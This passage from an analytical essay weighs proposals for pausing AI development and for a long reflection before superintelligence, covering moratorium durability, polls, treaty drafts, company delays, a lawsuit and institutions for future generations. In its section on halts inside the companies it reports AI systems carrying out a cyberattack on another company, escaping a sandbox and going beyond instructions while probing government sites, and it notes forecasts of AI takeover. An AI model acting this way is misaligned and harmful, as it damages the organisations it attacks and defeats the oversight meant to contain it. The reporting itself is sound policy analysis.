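Ord expects something similar with AI. He told 80,000 Hours that a moratorium probably becomes easier to keep the longer it runs. Investors who had bet on superintelligence would write off their losses, and others would not be eager to follow them. He also thinks each year of restraint strengthens the norm behind it. Just after 1945, people could say there had been no further nuclear attacks because there had been no other major war. When the Korean War ended without a nuclear attack, it began to look as though there was a norm against such attacks that nobody wanted to break.

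Wiblin put the opposite case to Ord. If governments impose a moratorium before the danger is plain, people may decide it was an overreaction, lift it, and refuse another when they need one. Ord replied that this could happen and that "we don't know" which effect is stronger.

The disagreement matters much more for a long halt than for a short one. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of governments lifting a moratorium in its first year. That chance could then stay the same, fall by a tenth each year as people get used to the ban, or rise by a tenth each year as they grow tired of it:

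| Yearly chance of lifting the ban | Chance it lasts 10 years | Chance it lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year | 51% | 36% |
| Starts at 10% and rises by a tenth each year | 17% | Practically zero |

Which row is right probably depends heavily on whether and when companies expect a ban to end. Suppose a company can keep a banned project ready for $1 billion and would earn $5 billion from it if the ban ended. Staying ready makes sense as long as the company thinks the ban has more than a 20% chance of ending in time. Under a pause with a fixed end date, the company will almost certainly stay ready and lobby against any extension. Under an open-ended moratorium, it has more reason to move on to other work. This is a further argument for Ord's preference for a moratorium over a pause.

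But other pressures grow with time. Wiblin pointed out that companies which had been behind would catch up with the leaders at the permitted limit, so many more could be ready to race when the ban ended. Some halts also end while people still want to do the work. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. Virologists still wanted to do them, and the government resumed the funding in December 2017, after officials had drawn up a procedure for reviewing each proposal.

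### A halt that nobody can end

In the second row of the table, the yearly chance of lifting the ban shrinks so quickly that the ban has about a 36% chance of never ending. That might please someone who fears superintelligence, but it would not please Hanson, because he thinks a Long Reflection could go wrong in the same way, with people finding the ban easier and easier to keep.

Hanson points out that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could veto the end. The reflection might then continue forever, even if most people had tired of it.

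The people in charge could make this more likely. Pierson notes that those with authority over others can use it to change the rules in ways that give them more authority, so a small advantage can become a very large one. Officials who enforced a worldwide ban would have a good opportunity to do this, and most of them would presumably believe the ban was necessary. American warships ended Japan's isolation after two centuries, but there would be no outsiders to intervene in a reflection that included all of humanity.

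How long such a regime could last depends partly on whether it had superintelligence. A paper cited by MacAskill and quoted on the blog Crooked Timber argues that an institution with advanced AI and the backing of most of the world's powers could pursue its agenda "for at least millions of years". Crooked Timber objects that this presupposes something close to world peace. Ord places the reflection before superintelligence, so its defenders would be human. They would die, and their successors might disagree with them.

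Hanson's veto is also avoidable. If each of ten governments has an 80% chance of wanting to lift a ban, a rule requiring all ten to agree would lift it 11% of the time, as before. A rule requiring seven to agree would lift it 88% of the time. If each government's chance were only 30%, the seven-of-ten rule would lift the ban about 1% of the time. Governments influence one another, so these figures are inexact, but such a rule would protect a ban considerably without letting any one government prolong it alone.

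The more pressing problem with vetoes is that they can block changes to a treaty but can't stop a government from leaving it. As long as countries are sovereign, a small group of them is more likely to end a moratorium too early than to keep it going too long. Hanson's fear becomes realistic only if someone can hold every country to the ban, and he doubts that a broad Long Reflection could work without that power.

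### Would anyone still be reflecting?

A reflection could also persist while its members got worse at thinking. One critic of MacAskill's proposal argues that people reason well partly because they suffer when they don't. Tribes with false beliefs about animals went hungry, and armies and firms that misunderstood their situation lost to those that didn't. A Long Reflection that restricted growth and rivalry would remove many of these penalties.

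Ideas would still compete for believers, and the critic worries about which ones would win. An idea can spread because it is true or useful, but also because it is fun to believe, makes its believers look good, helps them demand resources together or lets them shame anyone who disagrees. If false beliefs did less harm to the people who held them, these other advantages would matter more.

The critic expects politics to deteriorate as well. If an economy grows by 2% a year for thirty years, a group whose share of total income falls from 20% to 15% still ends up about 36% richer. Without growth, it ends up 25% poorer. People in a stagnant economy can gain only at one another's expense, so they have more reason to put their effort into claiming a bigger share. Moral arguments help them do this, but the people who make them have already decided on the conclusion.

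MacAskill's safeguards don't fully address these worries. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, but the critic points out that people also distort the truth by avoiding awkward questions, or by repeating an analysis until they get the answer they want. MacAskill also suggests that free migration would help show which societies are better to live in. But a society might attract people because it lives off its neighbours, and a limit on countries' populations could force the most attractive one to close its borders.

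This is a strong argument against a reflection that stops growth and competition. It is much weaker against the narrow reading, under which businesses can still fail and bridges can still collapse. It also overstates how well competition guides morality. Understanding cannons helps people win wars whatever they think of slavery, and slave-owning societies flourished for thousands of years. The critic accepts that physical success doesn't reveal moral truth, but thinks practical work teaches people habits of careful thought that they can then use in ethics.

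Even on the narrow reading, growth could not continue indefinitely. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 380 times larger after 300 years and about 10<sup>86</sup> times larger after 10,000 years, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A wait of a few centuries could therefore avoid stagnation, but one of 10,000 years could not. Settling other star systems wouldn't solve this. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so doubling the time available would give them at most about eight times as much space, and steady growth would soon far outpace that.

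There is some historical evidence that people can make moral progress without growth. Average incomes hardly rose for most of the three thousand years of moral improvement that Ord relies on. Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates all lived in economies that were almost static by modern standards. But the abolition of slavery and votes for women came mostly in the past 250 years, when growth was much faster.

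Pierson argues that political beliefs are path dependent too, because people readily accept information that fits what they already think and filter out the rest. The views that happened to be popular when a reflection began could therefore shape its conclusions thousands of years later. Rivalry between independent societies offers some protection, since each may start from different views. China's Hundred Schools of Thought competed while the country was divided into warring states, and the first emperor to unite it is said to have burned their books. The narrow reading would leave countries separate, unless enforcing its few prohibitions required a world government.

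## What have the attempts to pause AI shown?

The first big public attempt to pause AI came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model on the market. In an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, more than 30,000 people called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

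No major developer stopped. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In July, Musk announced a new AI company, which he had registered shortly before the letter came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had set that schedule itself and could change it at any time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought six months was far too short. That November, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park and agreed that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They discussed testing models but did not agree to stop anyone from building them.

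### From six months to a ban

In October 2025 the same institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The proposed ban is a moratorium in Ord's sense because it has no end date. Bengio signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. So did former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

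Such different people could agree on the statement partly because it is so short. It leaves out a technical limit and a means of enforcement, which are the parts governments would argue about.

Other campaigners have tried to fill in those parts. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The 2025 draft treaty that would require owners to switch off chips nobody can verify is more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would stop any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The researchers who drafted it concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

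A treaty drafted in 2025 would limit training runs to about a twentieth of the computing that GPT-4 is thought to have needed. In 2023, campaigners had accepted GPT-4 and wanted to stop only the systems that came after it. Better training methods had since made smaller runs more dangerous, so the treaty's drafters wanted a much lower limit. If training methods keep improving in this way, each year without an agreement will make the eventual agreement more intrusive and harder to sign.

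### What the public will support

Most Americans tell pollsters that they favour slower or safer AI development, but how many say so depends on the question:

| Poll | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A pause on AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
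| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The first two polls were taken within a few months of each other. The words "some kinds" may explain part of the gap, since they let people support a pause without giving up any kind of AI they like. The institute's question is weak for a different reason: few people would say they want superhuman AI before anyone has shown that it is safe. Only Gallup mentioned a drawback, slower development, and it is a mild one. None of these pollsters asked whether people would still want a halt if it delayed a cancer drug by ten years or if China refused to join.

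Coleman and colleagues found that preventing extinction also ranks low among Americans' priorities. Politicians could probably pause AI without angering most voters, but until recently few voters would have punished them for not pausing it.

### Halts inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), did not call for a pause, but the tools would give people the option to slow down later. The reason they gave was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

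OpenAI halted the development of its models that same month, after the disclosure that one of its systems had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

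*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a second halt in September. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company promised to resume only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again.

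These halts show that a leading developer will stop for a while when its own systems alarm it. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as stopping and when it was safe to start again, and its rivals had not promised to stop.

The government was unwilling to make them promise. Condon quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A few days later, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

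### Asking a judge

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Neither the companies nor the government had been willing to impose such a halt. The complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable.

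Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They object to practices that include building superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. No defendant had responded by the day after the groups sued.

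The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which this law has required of private parties since 2004. California's supreme court made the requirement easier for campaign groups to meet in 2023, when it ruled that staff time diverted to fighting the practice can count as such a loss. Even a complete victory would bind only these five companies, and Chinese developers could carry on.

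### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the only leading company to have announced a delay that it says was not a response to an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached the most dangerous levels of ability.

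On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company was prepared to wait longer if necessary.

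Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

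The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is how long the start of one training run will be delayed. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing new methods and improving the models they already have, with help from those models. They can apply what they learn to the delayed run, so nearly all the progress that would have happened in those six weeks still happens.

Anthropic loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. Suppose, in a much cruder calculation than the forecasters' own, that the new model would make research 6% faster than the existing ones do. Anthropic would then lose about two and a half days of progress by getting it 42 days late. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the same delay would postpone later discoveries by about three weeks. Those discoveries would be postponed by the full 42 days only if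 Anthropic stopped all its research for that time, and so did any rival close enough to make them first.

Amodei could still be right that the delay is expensive, because a model released six weeks late loses sales to one released on time. The delay could also be worth more than the forecast suggests if Anthropic uses it to make its next model much harder to steal, because the forecasters estimated only when dangerous AI will arrive, not how well prepared people will be.

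Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing pretraining. In a discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has begun letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, which may eventually settle such questions.

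### A short wait that repeats

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This second measure sounds smaller than the first but might have a larger effect. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Because the wait applies to every new model, its effects build up. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model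 to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These are all forecasts of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But even the longest falls well short of Amodei's extra year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. He revised that to 85 after reading about the 14 days, and he thinks the driver should stop the car.

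### Why nobody stops for longer

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post explained how this can make sense for one company. Suppose Anthropic thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. A 20% risk of disaster is appalling, but if the others won't stop, stopping alone raises it to 40%. However, every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, they will all race even though some of them must be wrong.

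Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is that a successful company with good safety practices pushes its competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but points out that a leader also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are nowhere near good enough.

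Shared limits would remove the fear of falling behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until people can understand and monitor AI better. One limit would be based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would help but prefer other proposals, partly because developers could cheat. For instance, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its score on ordinary text would understate its abilities.

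Investors have not yet objected to a short delay. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders did not expect a six-week delay to cost them much.

A halt of several years would be harder for Anthropic to afford than a short one. In a securities filing of November 2026, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take more than 13 years to bring in $895 billion, even if the company had no other expenses. During a halt, it could still serve customers with existing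 models. But its commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, and its managers presumably expect better models to bring in much of that growth. Its suppliers are building on the same assumption.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for that long alone without losing its lead. Even Amodei's year or two of slowdown would use up the whole lead, unless export controls on chips lengthened it. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible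 without falling behind.

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in 2026 but put very little in writing. Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet that Amodei cites. Axios reported that they would also begin a regular dialogue on AI. Condon says Trump agreed to share information about the dangers and to coordinate on safety.

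Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what these were. In its account, the Chinese government said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

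Nobody reported an agreement to stop or limit the training of AI models. A hotline is still worth having, and small agreements can come shortly before larger ones. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline less than two months before they signed the treaty banning open-air nuclear tests, but by then they had been negotiating over testing for almost five years.

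### Will visible danger change their minds?

Ord expects agreement to become easier. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that people currently have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous. If progress is gradual, they will eventually only have to look at what existing systems can do. Leaders who believe their families and countries are in danger won't need a philosophical argument about the long-term future. Mass unemployment could also make slowing AI popular with voters.

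He thinks racing, by contrast, becomes more dangerous the closer it gets to success, because the losing side may attack first, as it might if its rival were about to complete a perfect missile shield. This gives both sides a reason to negotiate, but only if both believe that superintelligence is near. That belief could also start a war if it took hold before they reached an agreement.

Events in the months after that interview gave his argument some support. After AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers, OpenAI halted its training, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and the two governments agreed to share information. But Trump, whose consent any treaty would need, still believed the fears were overblown.

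Ord's argument also depends on how much time people have. He thinks AI that speeds up its own development probably won't cause an explosion in ability, and his median date for AI able to transform the world is 2038. He accepts that a sudden jump could happen without the smaller accidents that usually lead people to regulate a technology. Others now expect something close to a sudden jump. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If they are right, leaders may have only about a year to reach an agreement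 once the danger is visible.

### MacAskill's other priorities

MacAskill, who once proposed waiting a million years, now works on other things. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in February 2026, he says that the character of AI systems is one of the most important and most neglected influences on the future. Millions of people already ask these systems for moral and political advice, and a handful of employees decide how the systems respond. Those employees could make better choices now, without waiting for a treaty.

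His larger aim is viatopia, his term for a state of society well placed to steer itself towards a very good future. The Long Reflection is one version of it, but others would not require everyone to stop. He compares the task to that of the convention that wrote the American constitution, which set up a way of making decisions and left most decisions to later generations.

MacAskill also worries about who would be in charge. Some people who fear extinction want one actor, or very few, to guide humanity through the dangerous period. He thinks anyone with total power would probably have mistaken values and would be less likely to reflect on them, because nobody could push back. If superintelligence is going to be built, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to build it rather than the United States alone, since any one democracy might become authoritarian but it is unlikely that five all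 would. He admits there is a "huge tension" in this, because such a coalition might have to shut down its competitors.

These are good reasons to work on something other than a pause, particularly for someone who thinks a pause is unlikely, but they are much weaker reasons to oppose one. Companies could also improve the character of their AI during a moratorium, and would have longer to do it.

### How much can three years tell us?

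Less than four years passed between the 2023 letter and Amodei's second essay. Campaigners failed to get an international halt in that time, but the period is too short for this to be very discouraging. Governments have usually taken longer than that to negotiate limits on weapons, even when they badly wanted an agreement. If there had been a 20% chance of a halt being agreed each year, there would have been about a 44% chance of seeing none by now.

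The halts that did happen are not much reason for comfort either. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work for a time, on terms they set themselves, and no rival overtook either company while it waited. During a twenty-year moratorium, companies would repeatedly have to hold back while rivals overtook them, with different executives and politicians in charge each time.

Nobody has yet kept an AI halt going against the wishes of a company that wanted to resume, so there is no data for calculating how likely such a halt is to end in a given year. The histories of constitutions and arms treaties are still much better evidence about a wait of decades than anything AI companies have done, though even those histories are short compared with a wait of centuries.

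## What would have to change in people and institutions?

A halt lasting decades or centuries would have to survive ambitious leaders, nervous rivals and agencies that stop doing their jobs. People who still want one have proposed changing human beings, changing institutions, or changing the plan so that it depends less on changing either. A change is worth making if there is some evidence that it removes a known obstacle, and if it is not itself one of the irreversible steps that the halt is meant to postpone. Stocker thought Ord's original plan failed to meet the second condition.

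### Dai's eight flaws

Wei Dai wants the largest change in people. Dai prefers the name "Long Self-Correction" because "Long Reflection" suggests that people have only lacked time to think. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists eight flaws that Dai expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI:

- People have no workable moral framework. Judging acts by their results, by rules or by character all lead to serious problems.
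- They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
- They don't notice how bad they are at either.
- Everyday morality is partly a contest for status, and in most places it discourages careful thought.
- People badly want power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, and they seldom admit this when they discuss the future.
- Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily lead them astray.
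- They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.
- They underestimate all of this and so trust partial solutions, such as having the right people win the AI race.

As evidence of overconfidence, Dai cites FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruist causes and later went to prison for fraud. One reader replied that the case looked like plain fraud, and another that it would never have happened if Bankman-Fried had followed ordinary moral rules. They have a point about everyday ethics, which works tolerably well without a complete theory. But people developed its rules over centuries of dealing with one another, and they have no such experience of deciding what to do with a galaxy.

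Correcting these flaws would remove several obstacles. Leaders who cared less about power would have less reason to race, and citizens who were harder to manipulate would be harder to talk out of a ban. Dai has no method for correcting them, but finds hope in the fact that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" improved over a very long time. They may go on improving if they preserve the conditions that allowed it and let nobody gain the power to end the process for good.

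Ord, who is optimistic for much the same reason, told Dai he saw the two proposals as parts of one thing. He would add scientific work on what humanity can achieve and the trade-offs along each route. He also admitted he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

One of Dai's readers attributes the improvement to changed incentives. A rich person in 2026 has machines and paid staff, and doesn't need slaves. Cameras let the public see when famous people behave badly and punish them for it. The reader thinks people are no better than they were, citing their treatment of animals, and would behave worse again if the incentives changed. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because many British plantations still made money when Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, and the government borrowed heavily to compensate the owners. But if the reader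 is even partly right, people won't become better just because time passes.

The evidence about one item on the list is better. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015, about an hour of training in probability made volunteers' forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. Those forecasters found out within months whether they had been right, but people who plan for the next thousand years or work on moral philosophy get no such feedback.

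Another reader asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and suspected that the answer was "never". This is a problem for Dai, because people who can't tell that they are incompetent also can't tell when they have improved enough, and might declare success too early. A third reader proposed an easier target, which is for societies to keep learning by trial and error but keep their errors small and slow enough to survive. People would then have to prevent a few unrecoverable mistakes, much as in the narrow reading of the Long Reflection, but human nature wouldn't have to change.

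### Is the desire for status a flaw?

The most detailed reply to Dai defends status-seeking as a possible "Chesterton fence", after G. K. Chesterton's advice that reformers not take down a fence until they know why it was put up. The reply argues that status motivates people to work hard, and may be their main motivation now that religion has less influence. People also defer to institutions somewhat regardless of how good their work is. If everybody judged each official report strictly on its merits, institutions might lose the authority they need to function.

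A moratorium would depend on that authority. Most people who obeyed the moratorium would never have examined the case for it, just as most drivers have never examined the case for a particular speed limit.

Status can also work in a moratorium's favour. Ord hopes that researchers will come to despise anyone who builds superintelligence, and such a norm works largely because people care what their colleagues think. A reader mentions the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, whose School for Moral Ambition presents doing good as the prestigious choice and offers competitive fellowships to the kind of students banks and consultancies usually recruit. Dai would like people to study when status and altruism diverge, not only exploit the connection between them.

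The Chesterton reply argues that the real bottleneck is a weakness Dai mentions only in passing: people coordinate badly on a large scale. They need to coordinate to contain the dangers and to protect any period of self-correction, however long it lasts. Hauser's experiment supports this, because a binding vote achieved what his players' good intentions had not.

Dai's proposal does best on reversibility if people correct themselves through argument and education, because their children can still disagree. Direct changes to the mind could be harder to reverse. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill warns that people may eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could then choose never to doubt again. A tool that could remove the flaws Dai describes could also make them permanent.

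### Would longer lives help?

Stocker suggests that people could sustain a long wait only if they lived much longer, because most of those taking part would then live to see its end. If people lived for 1,400 years on average, as in Bostrom's calculation, about 81% of those alive at the start of a 300-year reflection would live to see it end, as would about 49% for a 1,000-year reflection. For a 10,000-year reflection, only about 1 in 1,300 would. The average lifespan would have to be about 14,400 years for half of them to see the end.

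Longer lives would also weaken the selfish case for building superintelligence quickly. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, someone with 40 years left should accept up to about a 97% chance that a launch kills everyone. If ordinary medicine had already given that person 700 years, the limit would fall to 50%. At 1,400 years, launching would not lengthen their life at all. A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would remove one of the strongest motives for breaking a moratorium, though people might still break it in the hope of a much better life, or of power.

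Stopping ageing fails the reversibility test. Stocker points out that whether to extend lives so far is the kind of question the reflection was meant to consider. MacAskill calls death "a natural brake" on how long values and people in power persist, because each generation differs somewhat from the last. Without death, the people in power when the treatment arrived might stay there.

It isn't clear how much political change depends on rulers ageing and dying. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites two conflicting pieces of evidence. Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways. Both could be right, since Stalin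 and Mao were far more secure than the average dictator and both died in office. Over centuries, one ruler that secure could be enough to decide questions that everyone else was still debating.

A reader of Dai's post made the less drastic suggestion of preserving people at death, with some prospect of reviving them later. If doctors could do this reliably, even the young might start to think of the distant future as their own. A preserved person would lose nothing by waiting a thousand years as long as somebody looked after the storage, so people would have a reason to want stable institutions as well as a long future.

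Nobody knows whether preservation would change how people behave. Countries where traditions that teach rebirth are strong don't obviously plan further ahead than others, though those traditions ought to give their followers a similar stake in the future. Companies have frozen several hundred people and revived none, and in the 1970s, bodies stored at a cemetery in Chatsworth, California, thawed after the money ran out. Still, a society could try preservation and later give it up without committing itself to anything.

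### Bodies for future generations

People not yet born can't vote, and many eligible voters are old. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that over 40% of eligible voters in Germany are over 60. On Bostrom's argument, older people have the most to gain from hurrying. Since the early 1990s, democracies have set up at least 25 public bodies to represent future people's interests to governments and parliaments.

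Wales has one of the most ambitious laws to protect future generations. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act (2015) requires public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. A commissioner advises these bodies, and the commissioner's greatest power is to review a body's work and make recommendations. According to the official notes to the Act, *Sections 20 to 22*, the body must follow a recommendation unless it decides it has a good reason not to, in which case it must explain why and say what it will do instead.

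In practice this is a duty to reply. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, told the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee that it was "not a strong power". The committee reported on the Act's first decade in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Commissioners had used the power twice in ten years, and an accounting rule stopped Walker from saving money for another review. His office had about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000. Campaigners said that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision.

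The committee found mixed results and low public awareness. The Act has had some influence on what officials do. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that all 13 boards that bring local public services together are now assessing the risks of climate change, up from half before the commissioner's 2025 report. But several witnesses told the committee that it was hard to prove the Act had caused any particular decision. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, prefers to encourage a change of culture, though she would let commissioners go to court over bodies that ignored a review.

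Finland gives the job to members of parliament. After a severe recession in the early 1990s, it created a Committee for the Future, whose 17 members respond to a government report on the country's long-term prospects. They also choose their own topics, which have included genetic engineering and humanoid robots, and the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* describes this freedom as one of the committee's strengths. But the committee doesn't examine bills or budgets, which take up most of the parliament's time. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, explain that this independence limits its influence. If it took up divisive subjects, its members would probably split along party lines as they do elsewhere, and if it avoided them it might become "a harmless, hardly noticed organ".

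Serving on the committee has a small but measurable effect on its members. *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) compared what members said in parliamentary debates before, during and after their time on the committee, and found that serving on it led them to say roughly one more sentence about the future in every 300.

Israel tried a stronger version from 2001 to 2006, when a commissioner for future generations could examine almost any bill and decide how long he needed to prepare an opinion on it. This let him hold up urgent legislation. With up to four staff, he launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. He tried to leave later generations as many choices as possible, without claiming to know what they would want. That is closer to the purpose of a Long Reflection than anything in Wales or Finland.

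The Knesset's commissioner for future generations hardly ever used his power of delay openly, because he thought a commissioner who does so "risks drawing antagonism from all sides" (quoted in Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017). A simple majority could abolish his office. Despite his caution, parliament left the post empty after his term, contrary to its own law, and abolished it in 2010. Members objected to the cost and to how much authority he had over their work.

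Bodies like these could make a government reconsider before leaving a moratorium, and a compulsory delay of a few months might be valuable if the decision came during a panic. But these bodies have worked on pensions, drinking water and coastlines, and the Israeli commissioner's remit excluded foreign and security policy, the area in which a government would decide whether to race for superintelligence. They pose no danger of irreversible change, but they are weak because the politicians they restrain can easily get rid of them.

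### Institutions that AI could preserve

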